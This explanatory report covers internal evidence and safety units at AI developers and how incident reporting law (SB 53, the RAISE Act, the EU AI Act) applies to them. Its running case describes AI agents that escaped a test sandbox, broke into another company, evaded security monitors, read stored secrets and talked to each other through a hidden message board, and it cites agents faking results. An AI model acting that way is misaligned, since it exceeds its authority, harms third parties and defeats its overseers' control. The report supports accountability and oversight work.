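# Internal evidence and safety units in AI companies: independence from management and protected reporting

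## What an internal evidence and safety unit does

An internal evidence and safety unit is a body inside an AI developer that keeps the evidence from incidents, receives safety concerns from staff, and deals with investigators. A developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, and an incident is any event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside its authority. After an incident, the developer holds nearly all the evidence and has the most to lose from what that evidence shows.

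Incidents are now too common to treat as freak events. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, has documented 44 cases in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes only cases that have come to light.

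The established office most similar to the unit is the inspector general, found in many US government agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that the Inspector General Act of 1978 gives these offices the authority to obtain agency records, subpoena information, and receive and investigate whistleblower disclosures. An inspector general's office is a statutory unit, meaning that law, rather than the agency's own policy, establishes it and sets its powers and protections. A developer can create a unit with similar tasks through internal policy, but it can also rewrite that policy.

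### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Agents running on two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They compromised parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to investigate their own systems. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which linked the agents to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July. On August 26 OpenAI released its report, and METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, released *Brief independent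 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Forlini (2026) observes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text and omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

### The three jobs

Keeping evidence means finding the material that could explain an incident, stopping anyone from deleting or altering it, and recording who has held it since. This is hardest when preservation conflicts with repair. In early July, days before the intrusion, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They preserved its storage before rebuilding it, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the rebuild also cleared the message board the agents had improvised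 there. While responders work to get a safe server running, the unit's task is to make sure that a complete copy of the old one exists and that someone can still vouch for it a year later.

The second job is to receive concerns, which include routine observations as well as accusations against a superior. In late May an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. The leaders who handled the July 5 security response did not know that the board existed or what the agents' messages to each other meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a period in which the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. An observation can fail to reach the people who need it even if nobody acts in bad faith. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*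 (2023) gives a harsher case, in which an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead, who wants to release it anyway, threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The same intake has to handle both kinds of report, and outside evaluators who work on a developer's premises may need it too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that these evaluators take significant concerns first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, and go to an independent oversight body if the matter is serious or stays unresolved.

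The unit's third job is to help outside investigators, who often come from several organizations at once. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it made its disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so the police had a complaint about an attacker that turned out to be another company's test. Hugging Face's own investigators told OpenAI that the address of one of its servers had appeared in their findings. METR and Redwood then came to OpenAI's offices, on terms agreed with the company, and needed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the inputs, reasoning, tool use and outputs of one agent's run. The unit has to locate such material, check that it is complete, find the staff who can explain it, and make sure that the police, the regulator and the researchers receive the same account of the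 facts.

On balance, the practical case for keeping these jobs together is stronger than the case for splitting them up. A staff concern is often the first notice that there is evidence worth keeping, and unprotected logs may be gone by the time the concern has passed from one department to another. The case for splitting the jobs is that an engineer with a complaint about the company may hesitate to bring it to the office that handles the company's dealings with the police, and that executives can control one body more easily than three. The engineer's hesitation is a real problem, but the unit can reduce it by separating the people who take reports from those who negotiate with investigators.

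### Neighbouring bodies and the three lines model

Most large companies already have departments that do something like one of these jobs. The usual way to sort them is the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. Schuett reports that most listed companies have adopted the model, especially in finance.

The first line is the people who produce the company's goods and services and are responsible for managing the risks this creates. The second line gives them expert support on risk, monitors them, and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors, not to the executives. The IIA revised the model in July 2026 but kept its core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

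A third line is useful because non-executive directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports on how far the board can trust the chief risk officer's methods. Bad news is more likely to reach the board when there are two reporting routes.

Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* describes an older version of the model that put research and development in the first line and legal and IT security in the second. A developer using that version would be arranged roughly as follows.

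| Body | Main work | Place in the model | Why it cannot stand in for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research team | Studies how models behave; builds and tests safeguards | First line when it builds safeguards, second when it reviews other teams' models | It may have designed the safeguard that failed |
| Security response team | Detects intrusions, contains them, restores systems | Second line, with first-line duties where it runs systems itself | Fast repair can destroy evidence |
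| Legal department | Advises and defends the company | Second line | Its client is the company whose conduct is in question |
| Internal audit | Checks whether risk controls work, following a plan that the board approves | Third line | It reviews controls and does not normally hold the evidence in a live case |
| Board safety committee | Oversees safety decisions on the board's behalf | Above the lines, as part of the board | Its members depend on what others bring them |

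Real organisations do not divide neatly into these rows. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, does second-line work by assessing models and safeguards and making recommendations to the leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is a board safety committee. In the July response, outside lawyers and the experts retained to assist them worked alongside the company's own teams. Lawyers bring discipline to an investigation, but their involvement also brings legal privilege, the right to withhold some of what they and their helpers produce from courts and investigators. That right is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a body meant to make evidence available.

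The unit's daily work (taking reports, securing records, answering requests) belongs to the second line, but the unit needs the third line's direct route to the board because the conduct it documents may be that of the executives. Internal audit already has that route, which is why Schuett proposes it as a trusted contact point for whistleblowers. A developer could therefore give all three jobs to its auditors, but then nobody inside the company would be left to audit how they handled the evidence. According to IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position*, the IIA's 2026 text requires safeguards to protect the audit function's independence when its head takes on second-line duties. Placing the unit beside internal audit, with its own direct route to the board and open to audit like any other department, avoids the conflict.

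### What independence means

The unit is independent if management cannot direct its findings, withhold the resources it needs, or punish its staff for doing their jobs. Management here means the chief executive and the senior staff who answer to them.

Each part of the definition blocks a different way of silencing the unit. Executives may dispute a finding and attach their objections to it, but they may not edit it or delay it until it no longer matters. Resources include computing power as well as salaries. METR estimates that its three-person investigation at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, because nobody could read more than a thousand very long transcripts by hand. A unit that must ask the research department for computing power can be unable to work even if its staff budget is generous. Punishment includes missed promotions and quiet removal from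 the meetings where decisions are made, which will deter everyone else in the unit just as a dismissal would.

Internal auditors use a similar test. The IIA, in text for its professional standards, bases independence on accountability to the board, access to resources and freedom from interference. The definition here lists punishment separately because the unit handles reports about named people, some of whom may control its staff's careers.

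None of this makes the unit independent of the company. IIA-Australia's *Internal Audit Independence Arrangements* (2025) describes internal auditors as part of the organisation, though they must be independent of its management. The developer pays the unit's staff, and they may lose their jobs if a finding leads to a ruinous lawsuit. Reporting directly to the board does not solve this, because the board also has a duty to the company. Where the chief executive dominates the board, reports to it may even end up back with management. An internal unit can therefore give directors, staff and regulators an account of events that the executives did not write, but regulators cannot treat that account as a substitute for the view of a party with nothing at stake.

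### What counts as evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, draw up an inventory of the technical evidence in an AI incident, from training data to the contents of a chip's memory while a model runs. For the unit's purposes the material falls into five kinds:

- Transcripts, which show what an agent did and the reasoning it produced along the way. In July they were METR's main source, together with the agents' messages to each other.
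- Model weights and versions. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a developer may save many versions of them. Investigators need to know which version was running, and need a copy if they are to test it again.
- Training records: the data, the settings, and the logs of what training rewarded. OpenAI went back to these and found that unauthorised communication between agents had risen over the course of a training run behind the research model.
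- Access logs, which record who or what entered a system, when, and with whose credentials.
- Staff messages and decision records. On June 27 OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A transcript could show what the agents were doing that day. Only the company's own records can show who gave that advice and what they knew.

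The fifth kind does not appear in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's inventory, which is wholly technical. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by including staff interviews, internal reports and incident records among the sources that auditors might use. The omission matters because incidents tend to have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these causes into faults in how developers built the system, conditions in its surroundings, and the agent's own errors in handling the task. It asks developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools so that investigators can tell these causes apart. The July incident also had another kind of cause, the decisions people made after the first alarms.

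Outsiders can rarely get much of this evidence without the developer's help. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the assistant's logs and instructions but cannot look inside the model. The company that supplied the model can check whether someone corrupted its training data. A regulator who arrives afterwards must infer the cause from inputs and outputs alone, which makes its conclusion less reliable. To learn more, the regulator needs the supplier's cooperation, and there is no standard procedure for getting it.

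Hugging Face was in a better position than that regulator because the attack took place on its own machines. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still could not tell which model had produced them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The information needed to identify the model was in OpenAI's records.

Developers have some good reasons to keep such material confidential. Wider access to technical information increases the risk of leaks, as Gomez and colleagues point out, and transcripts can contain users' private data. But secrecy also protects a developer from embarrassment, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive is at work. Public databases of AI incidents are not an adequate substitute, because contributions are voluntary and, as Ezell and colleagues find, the databases usually lack sensitive material such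 as an agent's reasoning. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), outside evaluators still need enforceable rights to inspect models and test procedures. Outside investigation is hardest for internal-only models, like the one that drove most of the July intrusion. An investigator can at least send questions to a public model and study its answers, but may not know that an internal model exists until the developer discloses it.

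## What AI law already requires inside the company

No AI statute in force appears to require a developer to set up an evidence and safety unit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, does not. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, mentions no such requirement when it sets out the duties under EU law, and it describes New York's RAISE Act as close to SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related. The conclusion is therefore firmest for California, weaker for New York and Illinois, and does not extend to other countries or industry-specific rules.

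To comply with these laws, someone inside the company still has to recognise that an event is reportable, establish when the company first knew of it, write the report on time, and keep the records that support it.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers models used only inside the company, since the threshold doesn't depend on release. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

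The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

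A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

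The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The standard report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but need not.

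Large developers must also send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state can therefore learn something about models that the public may never hear of, but it sees the developer's summary, not the assessment itself.

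SB 53 has almost no rules on keeping evidence. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted version for five years. No comparable rule covers transcripts, access logs or the model version running during an incident. A developer could therefore report an incident on time and then lose the material needed to check the report.

The penalties are also modest. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

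A less obvious provision, which could be more useful to the unit, requires every large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and what internal governance ensures that it does so. If a developer wrote an evidence unit into the framework, with a budget and a route to the board, the attorney general could penalise the company for ignoring that commitment. The protection would be incomplete because the developer could amend the framework to weaken the unit, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

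### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. On July 20, OpenAI found the credentials that linked its agents to Hugging Face, and it published its technical report 37 days later. A 72-hour rule running from that discovery would have required a report by July 23, when the company could have described what had happened but could hardly have explained why. A unit that works under RAISE therefore needs an agreed way to report uncertain facts and correct them later.

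Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. An auditor would also read the unit's records, though perhaps many months after an incident, and a developer that had kept only its final incident reports would have little to show.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act's safety requirements apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of California's threshold) to train a model deployed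 in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for this general duty. Kodama and Chen list these as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. A company that declines, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

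After the first report, a signatory must report again at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and the corrective measures the developer has taken or recommends. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. Someone has to keep the case open for months and be able to explain why one report differs from the last, which is much closer to the work of a permanent unit than anything SB 53 requires.

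The Code also comes closest to regulating how the company organises that work. Signatories are expected to assign responsibility for managing systemic risk, give their risk teams adequate resources, keep risk staff independent, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. They must also let staff challenge risk decisions and maintain channels for concerns. But a developer could meet these expectations by spreading the tasks across several departments. Kodama and Chen describe no requirement to put one person in charge of the evidence.

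Illinois's distinctive duty is the audit. The other three regimes compare as follows on incidents and records.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident, in four categories | Similar to SB 53 | Serious incident, graded by type of harm |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
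| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority | New York State | European AI Office |
| Duty to preserve evidence | None for incident evidence | None in Kodama and Chen's outline | Documentation for at least five years |
| Named responsible person | None | None in Kodama and Chen's outline | Responsibility for risk assigned within the company, but no evidence officer |
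| Internal-only models | Covered | Similar to SB 53 | Doubtful if the model never reaches the market |

RAISE's more detailed frameworks may add duties on records and responsible staff that an outline leaves out, so a developer subject to RAISE should check the statute itself.

### When an internal-only model breaks into another company

Suppose an internal-only model breaks into another company's systems during a hacking test and nobody is injured. The July incident came close to this. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert in June.

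Under SB 53, the categories that require death or injury do not apply. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk probably does not apply either. The definition of that risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks only if they could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only when a catastrophe has occurred, though one could argue that smaller harm counts if the attack carried a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale.

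That leaves deception, the only category that requires no harm. The developer would have to decide whether the model had deceived the developer as well as the company it attacked. In July the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to METR and Redwood's investigation. The exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour probably would not apply, because a hacking test is meant to provoke attacks on a target, not deception of the company running the test. The developer's lawyers could reply that evading monitors is part of hacking. They could also dispute whether the behaviour showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, since the statute gives no way to measure the increase.

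So California's law may require a report, and the company that would have to file it makes the initial decision about whether the law applies. A developer in this position should file. The report is short and exempt from public records requests, and filing late or not at all carries more legal risk if the attorney general later reads the law more broadly. The best argument against filing is that the company would be conceding, before finishing its investigation, that its model had deceived it. It can reduce that problem by stating which facts it has not yet established.

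The deadline is also uncertain, because SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report from when it "discovers" the incident but doesn't explain whose knowledge counts. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the report was due by August 4. If the June 27 alert counted as discovery, the deadline would have been July 12, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could fairly argue that the alert concerned a different event, since the intrusion had not yet begun. But the deception category covers what a model does to its own developer, and in June the agents were already using their improvised message board to move around OpenAI's network. A dated log of staff concerns would be the best evidence of what the company knew and when.

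New York's law was not in force in July. If the same thing happens after January 1, the developer will have 72 hours to report it, though it will probably be about as unclear whether the event qualifies.

In Europe, a break-in of this kind fits the category of a serious cybersecurity breach, which would require a first report within five days. The Next Web argues that this duty may not cover OpenAI's research model, because it applies only once a model is on the market and this one never was. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, supports this reading, since it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

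There are two reasons for caution. First, the word "before" fits a prototype awaiting release better than a model that a company uses internally for months and never intends to sell. A regulator could argue that the exclusion was written for prototypes, although it would still have to show that rules for models on the market apply to a model that was never released there. Second, some of the agents in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, not on the research model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by then, its part in the attack could require a report, and an analysis of root causes could hardly leave out the research model. The press claim is therefore probably right about an internal-only model acting alone, but it remains unclear whether the July incident was reportable. Even if it was, the Commission could not have compelled a report that month, because its enforcement powers were due to begin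 only in August 2026.

### The White House Accord

The most recent commitments on internal organisation are voluntary, and no court can enforce them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

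The accord's structure would suit an evidence unit well, because the board committee could receive the unit's findings and the outside auditor could check its records. A company that signed the accord and then arranged neither would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord itself.

SB 53 could make some of these promises enforceable. A large developer that copied its promises into its published framework would have to keep them or amend the framework openly. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have set up the promised controls might violate that rule. Both requirements are state law, which the federal proposals could displace.

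### One federal rule or several state rules

Congress has not yet passed a law on these incidents, but it has two relevant texts before it. One is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the US Department of Commerce and would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The law firm Baker Botts' client note *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

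Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, formally introduced the other text, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It too would send incident reports to Commerce, though state attorneys general could choose to receive them as well. Large developers would undergo an annual independent audit. Breaching the reporting or audit duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's penalty does not multiply by the day.

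The two texts also differ from SB 53 in ways that matter to an investigator. The summary from Trahan's office counts loss of control as a critical safety incident without mentioning death or injury. If the bill's wording matches, the FRONTIER Act would cover the break-in just described without any argument about deception. It would also require the very largest developers to give a licensed outside verifier access to unredacted records at any time. Anthropic's draft provides for periodic outside evaluations and would let the developer pay the evaluator directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

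Yeni Şafak also says the draft contradicts Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two conflict only if the draft is not strong, which is what the dispute is about.

Preemption, where federal law overrides state law, is the hardest question for both bills. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,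 and she may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

A single rule would simplify the unit's work. After one incident, its staff may have to apply several definitions, meet deadlines of three, five and 15 days, and keep the resulting reports consistent. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes the general argument that companies need a standard they can follow in all 50 states and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. The point about small businesses has little relevance here, because they do not train models with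 10²⁶ operations. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035 also adds little support, because it concerns state AI laws in general and relies on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

A better argument is that a model that escapes its developer's control will not stay within one state, and a federal agency can draw on intelligence and technical staff that a state emergency office lacks. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing that draft unchanged but favoured a similar law with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

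The main objection is timing. States have acted while Congress has not, and a federal law that froze their rules could leave everyone with an outdated definition of an incident. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and Fiefia replied that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter opposing the freeze. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued on the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Ordinary legal rules could then resolve any direct conflict.

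For incident reporting, a federal floor that lets states set stricter rules looks like the better choice. Most of the work in a report is finding out what happened, and sending the result to a second office adds little. SB 53 also provides a way to avoid duplication without preemption. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer that follows that rule then satisfies the state one. Under a floor, it is hard to decide which law is more protective when one has the shorter deadline and the other covers more incidents. A federal law should require that comparison to be made separately for each duty, so that a state does not lose its 72-hour limit because it defines incidents more narrowly.

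The state duties remain in force until Congress acts. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not repeal SB 53.

### Powers that the law does not yet give

An evidence unit needs a statutory duty to preserve incident material, and none of these laws clearly provides one. The EU's five-year rule comes closest, but it covers only the documentation of an incident, so a developer might satisfy it with a careful written account after the original transcripts and model version were gone. In the Hugging Face case, the demand to preserve documents came from outside AI law. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to keep its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. By then, the July rebuild of OpenAI's internal server had cleared the agents' message board. A useful duty would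 begin when staff first suspect an incident, before the company has decided whether it is reportable, and would specify the raw material to keep.

The unit also has no official channel to a regulator. SB 53 places the reporting duty on the developer, so executives can decide that an event does not qualify, and the unit has no standing to file a dissent. Its staff could still use the channel that California must provide for members of the public, and some have separate protection as whistleblowers. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may choose whether to review those from the public. A law could fix this with little added burden by letting the head of the unit report in an official capacity and requiring the regulator to review that report as it must the company's.

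Finally, the head of the unit has no protected tenure. The Code's expectation that risk staff will be independent does not come with a fixed term of office, and retaliation rules generally help only after an employer has acted. Neither SB 53 nor the Code, as Kodama and Chen describe it, requires a developer to notify a regulator or give it a reason before replacing the head of the unit, who holds the evidence.

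## Making the unit independent of management

Until a statute protects the unit, its independence depends on what the developer writes into contracts, budgets and access permissions. An outsider can check these without judging anyone's character, and seven questions cover most of what matters.

### Seven tests of independence

1. Who appoints and removes the head? A head who owes the job to the chief executive has reason to avoid findings that embarrass the chief executive, even if nobody ever makes a threat. A regulator could make the appointment, but it would then share the blame for the unit's failures and might be slow to criticise them. The better choice is the board safety committee, voting without any executives. The term should be fixed, and the committee should have to give the regulator its reasons before it removes anyone.

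2. Who sets the head's pay, including shares? Shares tie the head's wealth to the outcome of the head's own investigations. Someone with $4 million in unvested shares (shares the company has promised but not yet handed over) would lose $400,000 if a finding cut the company's value by a tenth. The committee should set the salary and pay it in cash, and the company should replace unvested shares from an earlier job there with a fixed sum. Shares that the head already owns are harder to deal with, because a private company's shares may have no ready buyer. At a minimum the head should disclose them.

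3. Who sets the budget? An executive who cannot dismiss the head can still leave posts unfilled. The committee should approve the budget for at least two years at a time, and it should include the computing power needed to analyse transcripts. A fixed sum will fall behind as the developer runs more agents, so a set share of its spending on training and testing is safer.

4. What may the unit see without asking? A request for files tells the people under investigation what the unit suspects, and it gives them time to argue about scope. Standing access to logs, transcripts and incident channels avoids both problems. It also creates more accounts for an intruder to steal, and staff who know that the unit can read everything may take their conversations elsewhere. Private messages should therefore stay closed until the unit opens a case.

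5. Can the unit impose a legal hold or stop a run? A legal hold is an order to stop deleting or altering material that an investigation may need. It costs little beyond storage, so the unit should be able to impose one at once and on its own authority. Stopping a training or testing run is more expensive, because costly hardware may sit idle and a release may slip. A temporary stop that lapses after 72 hours unless the committee extends it would give the unit time to copy evidence and reach the directors, and it would limit the cost of a mistake.

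6. Can the unit reach the board and the regulator directly? This means without an executive editing the message or sitting in the room. Regular private meetings with directors are worth more than an emergency right to call one, since everyone would notice if the head suddenly used it. The head also needs an official channel to the regulator, which current law does not provide.

7. Can the unit publish, or at least record dissent? Full publication could expose security weaknesses or disrupt a police inquiry, while a private note in a file can disappear. A workable middle course is to let the unit attach its dissent to anything the developer sends the regulator, and to publish a summary later with redactions that the regulator approves.

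The head's appointment and pay matter most, because a head who fears losing the job or a large part of the family savings may never use the unit's other powers. Access matters next, because a unit that learns of an incident weeks late has little evidence left to preserve, even if it has the formal authority to do so.

### What the internal audit proposals add

The most detailed designs for an independent office inside an AI developer concern internal audit, the third line in the three lines model. Schuett proposes that auditors have a direct reporting line, usually to the board's audit committee, but does not expect this alone to keep them independent, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. He describes staying independent as a continuing struggle for every audit department. He would therefore add outside checks, including external auditors and independent teams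 that attack a company's models to find weaknesses. He also thinks regulators should not rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily.

Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors report to the board, work apart from the product and safety teams, and have no incentives tied to building or releasing models. The auditors would be separate from the safety team because it designs many of the controls they have to check. Anyone who moved from the safety team into audit would need a cooling-off period before reviewing their own former work.

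The same authors compare three ways of staffing the department.

| Staffing | Independence | Knowledge | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Strong on paper, but outsiders may see a company marking its own homework | Deep knowledge of the company that builds up over time; audit skills may be lacking | Best, because staff work inside the company's existing protections |
| Shared: an internal head and core team, with outside specialists for particular jobs | More credible, because outsiders take part in the most sensitive reviews | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Depends on what the specialists may see |
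| Outsourced | Looks strongest, but suffers if the provider also sells the company consultancy | Experienced in auditing, weaker on the company's own systems | Worst, because sensitive material has to leave the company |

They favour the shared model, with a permanent internal head who can bring in specialists. A company can start with a different model. Monzo, a British bank, began with fully outsourced audit, then moved to the shared model, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

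Outsourcing suits an evidence unit less well than it suits audit. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. An auditor can usually wait that long to examine a control, but logs may be gone by then. On-call employees should therefore impose holds and copy records, and outside specialists can help with the analysis afterwards.

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need into four kinds by how much damage a leak would do. They see the clearest case for unrestricted access to organisation charts, board minutes and policies, which carry little risk. Written procedures and system documentation are more sensitive because they could show an attacker how the safeguards work. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive still, but without them an auditor can confirm only that a procedure exists, not that anyone follows it. Model weights,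 system logs and infrastructure details carry the highest risk. An auditor who cannot see them can offer only limited assurance about the technical controls, and should tell the board this.

Stolen weights could let an attacker run a dangerous model without its safeguards. To reduce this security risk, Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access the job requires. General auditors would read documents through ordinary company systems. Technical specialists would work in a clean room, a closed computing environment without an outside network, data export, clipboards, or screen capture. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt model weights, they might have to work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters. OpenAI has already used a lighter version of this arrangement when it gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, access to the private reasoning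 of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate.

An evidence unit could adopt most of these controls, but the board safety committee or internal audit should hold the clean room's log, not the company's security managers. The log records everything users do, so managers who read it could follow an investigation into their own conduct as it happens. The unit also needs less access to weights than a technical auditor does, because it seldom has to examine them itself if it can order the developer to keep the right version.

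The evidence behind these proposals is indirect. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have both good auditors and little fraud. When he wrote, no leading AI developer appeared to have an internal audit department to study. Gomez and colleagues draw on professional standards, banking guidance and failures in other industries. They report no trial at an AI developer and say the best staffing arrangement needs more research. Both sets of proposals are sensible places to start, but nobody has shown that they would keep an AI company's auditors independent. Older offices with public duties inside private companies offer a longer record.

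### The quality control unit in drug manufacturing

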